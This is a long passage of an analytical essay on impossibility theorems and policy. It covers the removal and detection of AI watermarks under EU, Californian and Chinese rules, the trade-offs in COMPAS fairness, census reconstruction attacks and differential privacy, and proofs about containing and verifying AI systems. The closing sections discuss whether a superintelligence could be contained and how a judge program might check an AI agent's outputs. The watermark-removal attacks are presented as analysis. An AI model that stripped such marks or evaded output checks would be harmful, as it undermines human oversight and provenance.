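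*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested the assumptions more directly and reached a more favourable conclusion about watermarks. Altered texts still showed traces of the original after hundreds of changes, and automatic judges of quality often made mistakes. The attack removed the watermark in only 26% of cases, or 10% counting only texts that human reviewers still found good. These experiments don't refute the theorem, but they show that its assumptions can fail for current texts and tools. A more efficient attack could succeed more often. A regulator should therefore expect watermarks to stop careless users and slow down others, and shouldn't treat a missing watermark as evidence that a person wrote the text.

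### What the EU asks of providers

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video are marked in a machine-readable format and "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only to the extent that this is "technically feasible". The type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art all count in deciding how much a provider has to do.

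The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems that were already on the market. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to the same maximum as for a breach of Article 15 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on 20 July that exclude source code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, from the duty.

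*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a provider can meet the duty. The Code appeared on 10 June and is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and each country's authorities will judge this separately.

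According to the Code, "no single marking technique suffices" in most cases to meet all four requirements. Signatories must therefore use at least two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. The layers fail in different circumstances. A website that converts an image to another format may discard the metadata but leave the watermark in the pixels. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues still applies, because it covers any detection procedure with few false alarms, including one that looks for two marks.

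Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone, and requires it only for texts longer than 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended this threshold after critics complained that watermarks make AI writing worse. She replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that 200 tokens is about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Detection is also difficult near that length, as the z-scores above show. The Code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because uncertain results might mislead other users. It makes detection without a mark optional, on the grounds that the technology isn't mature enough.

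The Code separates ordinary processing from malicious attacks. Signatories must ensure that their marks are robust to ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping, and printing and scanning. For attacks, they must ensure that somebody assesses how well the marks resist. This distinction resembles that between weak and strong watermarks, although the Code refers only to unnamed "scientific reports" and to no theorem. The Code also counts paraphrasing as ordinary processing, and robustness to paraphrasing may be too much to ask. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but acknowledges that it won't survive a complete rewrite.

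The Code requires "low error rates" without giving a number. Its glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. If this definition is read literally, a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of zero. An authority should therefore also ask what share of marked texts the detector misses at several text lengths.

The general public must usually be able to use the detector for content the public may see, except plain text. If every user had a copy of the secret key, anyone could put a provider's mark on something a person wrote. A provider can prevent this by running the detector on its own servers, but in its guidelines the Commission aims for detectors that work on the user's own device. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a mark can be robust, very hard to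 forge and open to checking by anyone, if certain components exist. They include a way of summarising an image that stays stable under ordinary changes to the image, and a watermark with room for both the summary and a digital signature, which takes 512 bits for a common type. Good enough components are difficult to build, so the proof doesn't give providers a product they can use.

### Who benefits from "technically feasible"?

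Suppose someone floods the internet with AI-written articles that no longer show a watermark, and an authority investigates the company whose model wrote them. The company cites a theorem by Zhang and colleagues to argue that no watermark could have survived a determined attacker. This is a legal argument under Article 50(2), which required the company to do only what was technically feasible. If the Article required "robust" marks without that limit, the theorem would be a criticism of the legislators, and the company would first have to persuade a court to read "robust" less strictly, as it would with "resilient" in Article 15.

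The qualifier therefore favours the provider, though the provider may not need the theorem. The Commission's guidelines define a feasible solution as one that a provider can implement with "currently available technology, methods, and engineering practices", so nobody has to use a technique that isn't yet developed or on the market. The provider would only have to show that no available watermark would have survived the attack, and a laboratory test could show that more convincingly than a proof. The theorem becomes useful if the authority replies that the provider should have invested in something better, because if its assumptions hold, no investment would have produced a watermark that resists every such attack.

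In reply, the authority can ask the company to show that the attacker could do what the theorem assumes, and to explain how the articles lost the mark. If they lost it because a website changed the file format or an editor corrected a few commas, the theorem is irrelevant, since weak watermarks can survive such changes. If a competitor's watermark survives the same changes, the company can't defend itself by saying that its own engineers didn't know how to build one. Under the guidelines, technical feasibility doesn't depend on a particular provider's resources, although the cost of a solution can count separately.

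An authority could even cite the theorem, for example against a company that advertises its watermark as impossible to remove. A proof that a good method exists would be less useful to it. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that detection is possible with enough samples, but this doesn't oblige a provider to recognise a single unmarked paragraph. A publicly checkable watermark that depends on components nobody can build isn't feasible in the guidelines' sense either. On this reading, providers can use an impossibility proof as an excuse, but they have no duty to apply a method that has been proved possible until somebody turns it into working technology. The guidelines require providers to adapt as technology improves, so an excuse that works in 2026 may fail a few years later.

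The detection theorem is most useful to people outside this dispute, such as a student whose university relies on a commercial detector. Her lawyer can use it to challenge a claim that the detector is nearly perfect, because near-perfect detection would require machine essays to differ greatly from human ones. The theorem can't show that she wrote her essay, and evidence of how often the detector wrongly flags students who write like her would be more persuasive. A watermark with a high z-score would be harder for her to dispute, but as Anthropic explains, it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

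For now, courts will have to settle most of this without a common standard. On the day the grace period ended, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that EU-wide technical standards for marking were still in preparation (*欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. This is close to requiring a strong watermark, so a provider in California has even more reason to cite Zhang and colleagues than one in Europe. The act doesn't cover text, where marks are hardest to make reliable. The legislature later moved the start date to 2 August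 2026, the same day as the EU's.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, rely less on the mark being hard to remove. Providers must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, for content that could mislead the public, a label that people can see or hear. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. A proof that every watermark can be removed is no defence for a person who has removed one. But that person is hard to find, because a successful attack destroys the evidence that the content had a label.

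China therefore also requires online platforms to check what users upload. If the metadata contain a label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected. For unmarked text, the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues limits how accurately platforms can apply this last label. With a TV of 0.2, a platform would have to label at least 30% of human-written posts as suspected to catch half of the machine-written ones.

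## Two impossibility theorems that reached officials: risk scores and census privacy

American courts also use software that flags people as suspect, and someone wrongly flagged can lose their freedom. Mathematicians have proved limits on how fair such software can be and on how much a census can publish without exposing individuals. Both results figured in public disputes over what governments may do. The census result led an agency to adopt a numerical limit, while officials have mostly dealt with unfair risk scores through warnings and audits.

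### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), sells it to courts and prisons, and some judges see the score when they decide on bail or a sentence. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted people with medium or high scores as flagged.

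| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders who got a flag | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders who got no flag | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who didn't, and called the program biased. Northpointe replied, also correctly, that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants of either race reoffended.

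### Why the two measures conflict

Take 1,000 defendants from one group, and let $p$ be the share who reoffend, known as the base rate. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, so it correctly flags $1000\,p\,(1-\text{FNR})$ people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so every correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones on average. Dividing the wrong flags by the $1000\,(1-p)$ people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

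$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 350 of them. It also flags 233 of the 500 who don't reoffend, an FPR of 47%. In the second group, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 140 of the 700 others, an FPR of 20%.

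The program can have equal false positive rates for both groups, but then either the PPV or the share of reoffenders it misses must differ. To lower the false positive rate from 47% to 20% in the group with the higher base rate while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the program would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30% in the other group. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the program never flags anyone wrongly.

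Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, said that the gaps ProPublica found follow directly from using a program without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. The figures in the table support this, since putting them into the formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's apart from rounding. Chouldechova also showed that if flagged people get stricter penalties, unequal error rates can still produce a disparate impact, meaning a policy's unintended and disproportionate effects on one group.

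Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for scores that express a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

1. In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Statisticians call this calibration.
2. Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
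3. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The proof is short. Let $y$ be the average score of reoffenders and $x$ the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $py + (1-p)x = p$, or

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

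For a base rate of 50%, this means $x = 1-y$. For 30%, it means $x = 0.43\,(1-y)$. The same $x$ and $y$ satisfy both equations only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, so every reoffender must have a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%.

Unlike the instability theorems, these results don't depend on assumptions about high dimension, network size or the distribution of the data. They apply to any imperfect predictor, including a judge working without a computer. A developer can't avoid the conflict by choosing a different kind of model, but can reduce it by predicting more accurately.

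The base rates are open to challenge because ProPublica's data record new criminal charges, not crimes. Suppose 40% of each group reoffend, but the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded rates are then 36% and 24%, and a program calibrated to the records will give the first group higher scores on average, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The theorem still holds for the recorded data, but it doesn't show that one group really reoffends more than the other.

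### Is approximate fairness good enough?

No court would require exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that under slightly looser conditions, many models can satisfy fairness measures that seem incompatible. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's outputs to bring three fairness measures as close to equality as possible. In the paper's experiments, this reduced performance only slightly.

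How much a tolerance helps depends on the base rates. Suppose a rule allows each measure to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. With base rates of 50% and 45%, a program could have positive predictive values of 62.5% and 57.5% and false negative rates of 32.5% and 27.5%. Its false positive rates would then be 40.5% and 43.8%, so it would pass. If the second group's base rate were 30% instead, the same predictive values and false negative rates would give false positive rates of 40.5% and 23.0%, and the program would fail because these differ by more than 5 points.

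A developer could still meet the 5-point limit by flagging very few people. With base rates of 50% and 30% and a PPV of 60% in both groups, a program that misses 90% of reoffenders has false positive rates of 6.7% and 2.9%. The gap is within the limit, but people who don't reoffend are 2.3 times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. A rule with a tolerance would also need to limit the ratio between the two rates, or set a minimum share of reoffenders that the program must catch.

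Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had anticipated part of this reply. They proved that if their three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The disagreement is about how near is near enough, and the answer differs by place and program. Adjusting outputs can also create a legal problem in the United States. Using a different cut-off for each race makes an official decision depend on race, which American courts rarely accept.

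### What officials did about risk scores

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the best-known case, *State v. Loomis*, in July 2016, a few months before either proof appeared. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to let the scores determine the sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to warn judges that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who reads this warning still doesn't know whether to discount a score, or by how much. The four percentages in the table above, for each group in the judge's county, would be more useful.

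A 2019 Idaho bill, as introduced, would have banned pretrial risk tools until they were shown to be "free of bias", which it defined roughly as equal predictive success and balanced error rates across protected groups. If equal predictive success means equal positive predictive values, no imperfect tool could have met this definition where base rates differ between groups. The version that became law dropped this test. It requires the data and records behind a tool to be open to public inspection and gives defendants the right to see how their own scores were calculated.

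New York City did choose a measure for hiring software. Under a law it began to enforce in July 2023, employers must publish an annual audit that compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very unequal result and still comply. Selection rates also don't show who was wrongly rejected, and the argument about COMPAS was about errors of that kind.

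The EU's AI Act classes many tools that predict reoffending as high-risk, and Article 10 requires their providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't specify whether being unbiased means having equal error rates or equal predictive values. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order makes federal action over unequal error rates less likely, but it doesn't settle which measure a state court should use.

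So the company that builds the tool or the agency that buys it has usually made the choice. Legislators could make it themselves. They might decide that jailing people who wouldn't have reoffended is the worst error, and limit the gap in false positive rates. They could then use the theorems to see what they would be giving up, but they would still have to judge whether it was worth it.

### Too many accurate answers

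Publishing accurate statistics can similarly conflict with keeping people's answers secret. Suppose 1,000 people have each answered yes or no to a sensitive question. A statistics office never releases an individual answer, but it will report how many people in any chosen group said yes, with an error of at most 10. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that this isn't enough to keep the individual answers secret.

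The attacker looks for any list of 1,000 answers that fits everything the office has reported. Among the people this list wrongly marks as "yes", the true count of "yes" answers is 0, while the list's count is the size of the group. The office's answer for this group must be within 10 of both counts, so the group has at most 20 members. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 20 people as "no". It is therefore right about at least 960 of the 1,000 people.

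This attack needs answers about all $2^{1000}$ possible groups. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that far fewer questions are enough if the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people. An attacker can then use linear programming to recover almost the whole list quickly from roughly $n(\log n)^2$ randomly chosen questions. With a million people, errors have to be around 1,000 to prevent this.

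A statistics office can protect privacy by answering fewer questions or by answering them less accurately. The theorem doesn't show which method is better, and this became important when politicians started to argue about the census.

### Differential privacy and its parameter

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a way to measure how much protection random error provides. For example, people asked whether they have evaded tax could each secretly toss a coin. They answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has evaded tax then has a 75% chance of saying "yes", three times the 25% chance for someone who hasn't. Because both groups sometimes say "yes", the answer doesn't prove that any one person evaded tax.

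The interviewer can still estimate how many people have evaded tax. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers come from the second coin. The other 150 come from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 30% have evaded tax. The typical error of this estimate is about 3 percentage points.

The general definition compares two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record. A publication method $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\epsilon$ if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

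$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

In the interview the largest ratio is 3, so $\epsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more privacy. For a single count, a standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of $1.4/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1$ the published number is typically off by one or two people, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ by about 14.

The parameter $\epsilon$ also adds up when the same person's data is used more than once. If an interviewer asks the same person twice, with new coin flips each time, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from an evader as from a non-evader, and $\epsilon$ doubles to 2.2. An agency can therefore set a total $\epsilon$ for everything it publishes and divide it among its tables. The guarantee holds however much computing power or outside information an attacker has.

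### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies an individual's answers. To protect those answers in the 2010 census, the Bureau relied mainly on combining them into tables and on swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in nearby places. It then published about 150 billion statistics on 309 million people. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) explains that researchers had known since 2003 that individual records could be reconstructed from published statistics, but computers and software powerful enough to do it on this scale came later.

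In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) carried out the attack using 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. The simplest case was a census block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gave the resident's race, another the sex and age range, and a third the ethnicity, which together described a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the researchers treated each statistic as an equation about the unknown records and used commercial software to find whole-number solutions. For one block in Alabama with 16 residents, only one set of records fitted the tables.

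| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed records that match the confidential ones on block, sex, age range, race and ethnicity | 91.8% |
| The same, for blocks with one to nine people | 74.0% |
| Blocks for which only one set of records fits the tables | 70%, with 97 million residents |
| Correct inferences of race and ethnicity for 3.4 million especially vulnerable people in those blocks | 95% |

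Reconstructed records have no names. To add them, an attacker needs another database with names, addresses, sexes and ages. Only 37% of the records in the commercial files the Bureau bought around 2010 matched the census on these details, so an attacker with those files would have identified fewer people than one with better data.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much the reconstructions can differ. For the 97 million people in the table, they can't differ at all if ages are grouped into ranges. Across the whole country, no alternative reconstruction can differ from the confidential records in more than 20.1% of cases. Muralidhar's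 objection therefore still partly applies to the other 212 million people.

Other critics said the attack was no better than guessing. If 95% of a block's residents are white, an attacker who guesses "white" for everybody will be right 95% of the time without reconstructing anything. This is a good argument against relying on the 91.8%, but it fails for the 3.4 million vulnerable people, who are unique in their block by sex and age range and differ from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for them, while the attack was right 95% of the time.

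### Choosing epsilon for 2020

The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Early trial data used a total $\epsilon$ of 4.5. After users complained about errors, the Bureau raised it to 12.2 in an April 2021 trial. In June it settled on 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing.

An $\epsilon$ of 17.14 is a weak formal guarantee. It allows some results to be 28 million times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another, and even this limit can be exceeded in very rare cases. In the tax interview, an attacker would need 16 answers from the same person to exceed that $\epsilon$, and could then nearly always tell who had evaded tax. The real system spreads its $\epsilon$ over many tables and levels of geography, so no attacker gets 16 such answers about anybody. Abowd and colleagues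 found that the 2020 system defended against reconstruction attacks. The case for its privacy therefore depends on experiments as well as on the proof.

Critics on the other side thought the numbers were too noisy. State populations, which determine seats in the House of Representatives, stayed exact, but counts for smaller places did not. An error of five people is trivial in a congressional district of 760,000, but it is 10% of a block with 50 residents, the average for inhabited blocks in 2010. Christopher Kenny and colleagues reported in 2021 that the April trial data tended to undercount racially and politically mixed voting precincts, and errors like that don't cancel out when someone adds up similar precincts.

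In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy. They set no maximum $\epsilon$, but they give a buyer or regulator questions to ask, such as what the guarantee protects. For example, if a shop promises an $\epsilon$ of 1 for each purchase, a customer with 50 purchases may have an $\epsilon$ of 50. The guidelines also warn that programming errors and rounding can break a guarantee that is correct in theory, as happened with verified neural networks.

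### The 2026 ban on noise

NIST and the Census Bureau both belong to the U.S. Department of Commerce. On 4 June 2026, fifteen months after NIST's guidelines, the department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) the preferred method and permits suppression (leaving values out) only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, the method the Census Bureau had used since 1990, because the bureau counts it as noise.

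The order doesn't contradict the reconstruction theorem, because an agency that publishes few enough exact numbers can still protect people's answers. The theorem shows that an agency can't keep the old level of detail, publish exact numbers and protect everyone's answers all at the same time. The U.S. Census Bureau accepts in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups.

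Coarsening can also fail to protect anyone. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the brewery has 12 employees and the bottler 5 in North Bend, while the brewery has 30 and the bottler 8 in South Bend. The Bureau publishes only totals for pairs of firms: 17 for North Bend, 13 for bottling and 20 for the two publicly owned firms, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Adding 17 and 20 counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottler once. Subtracting the 13 bottling employees leaves 24, which is twice the brewery's total, so the brewery has 12 employees.

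The Census Bureau relied on suppression until 1990. Abowd and Hawes report that it stopped because users disliked the missing data and because the method didn't fully protect people. For the 2020 census, Abowd and colleagues compared differential privacy with suppression and stronger swapping. They concluded that the alternatives either failed to protect confidentiality or made the data too poor for drawing voting districts.

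Supporters of the order argue that users can see when a value is missing or a range is wide, whereas data with added noise looks like any other data. This is a fair objection to swapping, because the Bureau kept important details of its swapping method secret. It is a weaker objection to differential privacy, because an agency can publish the amount and type of noise without reducing the protection, and users can account for it.

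*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports on an August meeting where the Bureau's leaders explained the order. They said that reidentifying people remains unacceptable and that no product would end. Random rounding is still available for some products, though not for the 2030 census. This method might change a count of 12 to 10 with probability 60% and to 15 with probability 40%, which is hard to distinguish from adding noise. Hart's list of questions that the Bureau still has to answer includes how to measure disclosure risk without $\epsilon$.

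Dwork considers the order political. She points to an explainer from the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from the census. The law requires that such answers stay hidden. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that the White House budget office was reviewing a proposal to add a citizenship question to the 2030 census. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the order had enough technical support.

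The ban applies only to new products. The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey, will change over gradually by 2029. Some employment statistics will keep their noise until the Bureau renegotiates agreements with states that require it.

Two lawsuits have challenged the Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, but neither has produced a decision on whether the Bureau may add noise. Alabama sued in 2021, but a three-judge court refused to block the method, and the state dropped the case. Republican groups in Florida sued in September 2025. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* records that judges dismissed their case in February 2026 because it came too late. By July, the groups were challenging only imputation, the Bureau's way of filling in missing people, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion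 & Order* (2026) dismissed that complaint too, for lack of standing and for lateness. The U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 26-205* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider the appeal on 13 November and records no ruling by late that month.

### "Singling out" in European law

Coarsening is also disputed in European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous data, and its recital 26 mentions "singling out" as a way to identify someone. A method called k-anonymity coarsens or suppresses details until at least $k$ people share every published description. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, concluded that this method eliminates the risk of singling out, whereas differential privacy "may not".

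Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim reached the opposite conclusion in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019). They had to define singling out carefully, because a guess can single someone out without any data. Among 365 random people, the description "born on 30 April" has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one. Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack only if it singles someone out with a description so specific that it would almost never fit anyone in the dataset if it were guessed blindly.

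Suppose a hospital publishes k-anonymous records with $k$ = 5, and one description covers five women who share an age range, a district and twenty medical details. A random group of patients would rarely include anyone who fits it. An attacker adds a condition that one person in five meets, such as a birthday within a certain 73 days of the year. The probability that exactly one of the five women meets it is $5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4$, or 41%. If so, the attacker has a very specific description that fits one patient. Cohen and Nissim proved that k-anonymity does not prevent attacks of this kind and that differential privacy does.

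The attacker still doesn't know the woman's name, or whether the attack worked. Cohen and Nissim accept that singling someone out may be only a step towards real harm, and that their definition captures only part of the legal concept. A court could adopt a different definition, so the proof doesn't by itself make k-anonymity illegal. But an authority that still claims k-anonymity eliminates the risk of singling out would now have to explain what it means by the term.

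### Why only one dispute produced a number

Dinur and Nissim's theorem showed that accurate answers reduce privacy, and three years later differential privacy provided a measure of that loss, $\epsilon$. An agency can calculate $\epsilon$ from the design of its own system, add it up over all its tables, and enforce a limit before it publishes anything. Nobody has found a comparable way to combine false positives, false negatives and predictive value into one accepted measure of unfairness.

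Fairness rules can still include numerical limits. A state could require that false positive rates differ between groups by no more than 5 percentage points, and an auditor could check this from court records. But choosing a different measure, such as the gap in predictive value, would often favour a different program and different defendants. For the census, Congress had settled the equivalent question of priorities by making confidentiality a legal duty, and one agency controlled every table. No legislature has similarly told American judges which errors matter most.

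The value of $\epsilon$ was nevertheless a political choice. The Bureau more than quadrupled it between its early trials and the final data, largely to satisfy people who wanted more accuracy, and no theorem determined how far to raise it. Hart argues that the Bureau had presented this decision as technical. Michael Hawes, who wrote about the 2020 system with Abowd, said while chairing the August meeting that finding the right balance is "inherently a policy decision".

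Officials can also stop using a number whenever they want. The Commerce order removed $\epsilon$ from the Bureau's future products without disproving any of the mathematics, so the conflict between detail, accuracy and privacy remains. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, which should show how much local detail the Bureau has to give up.

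## General-purpose models: undecidability and the demand for proof

The Census Bureau decides which tables it will publish, so it can calculate in advance how much they will reduce people's privacy. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't list what the model will do, because people use it for everything from recipes to running other software. Some computer scientists have concluded from theorems proved in the 1930s that nobody can ever show that a sufficiently powerful system is safe. Others want regulators to require a mathematical proof of safety before such systems go into use. The theorems don't rule out such proofs, but so far people can write them only for narrow parts of what an AI system does.

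### Why no checker works for every program

Turing's theorem concerns the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program doesn't always show whether it will stop, since a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

Suppose a program $H$ could always determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ would stop if it received its own text as input. $D$ runs forever if $H$ outputs "yes" and stops if $H$ outputs "no". When $D$ receives its own text, it does the opposite of what $H$ predicts, so $H$ is wrong and no such program can exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input.

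In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as the number of lines, which is easy to count.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to harm. For any program $T$, we can build a new program that first runs $T$ in isolation and then harms people. The new program does harm only if $T$ stops. A checker that could decide for every program whether it will harm people would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

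The proof is correct, but it has little to do with AI. If the new program plays a song after running $T$, the same argument shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it will play a song.

### From every program to one program

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can predict what particular programs will do. Their argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, adds the assumption that the machine can run any program on any input and that one of its available operations harms people. Predicting the machine then means predicting every program, which is impossible. The research organisation that employed two of them announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

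A few weeks later, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers likewise reason successfully about particular programs every day, and they could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

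Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can be contained in some respects. A web browser runs whatever scripts a page contains, and nobody has a general method for predicting whether a script will stop. But if the browser gives scripts no command for reading the files on a disk, no script can read them. To prove this, an engineer has to examine only the browser's commands, not what the scripts compute. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues assumes that the harmful operation is always available, so it doesn't apply if an engineer removes that operation or puts a check in front of it.

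This works only if someone can identify the harmful operations. A chatbot may only be able to display text, but text can persuade a person to do harm. It would then be difficult to say which texts are harmful, even if the halting problem were solvable.

A regulator also doesn't need a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. Undecidability rules out a checker that always answers "safe" or "harmful" and is never wrong, but not one that answers "proved safe" or "not proved". Such a checker can avoid approving any harmful program by rejecting everything it can't analyse, including the troublemaker's program $D$, but it will also reject some safe programs. Medicines agencies already work this way. They have no method for determining whether an arbitrary molecule is safe, so they require the company to supply evidence about the one it wants to sell.

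Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true only if the checker must always reach a verdict. They also argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine restricted in this way couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but no theorem supports this forecast about what restricted machines can do.

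### Systems that are built to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also start from Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, which here means that it really pursues the objective its developers specified. They conclude that developers should build systems out of parts with proven properties, instead of training a system and trying to establish its alignment afterwards.

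A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so the halting problem doesn't arise for a single pass through it. In principle, one could check every input, but there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The obstacle is the number of cases, as it is for the larger networks in the verification competitions.

The same is true of real computers in general. Their memory is finite, so in principle a large enough computer could decide whether any program on them stops. But a machine with only a million bits of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.

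A chatbot adds one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text, and an AI agent may then start another round. Melo and colleagues note that developers already cut off a model's text after a fixed number of steps, and propose a similar limit for the whole agent. They would also run each output through a "judge", a program that decides whether it is acceptable, and replace any rejected output with a stock reply that the judge accepts. The combined system's output then provably passes the judge, even if nobody understands the network inside the system.

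A judge that checks whether an answer is a number between 0 and 1 is trivial to write, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether medical advice is harmful. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

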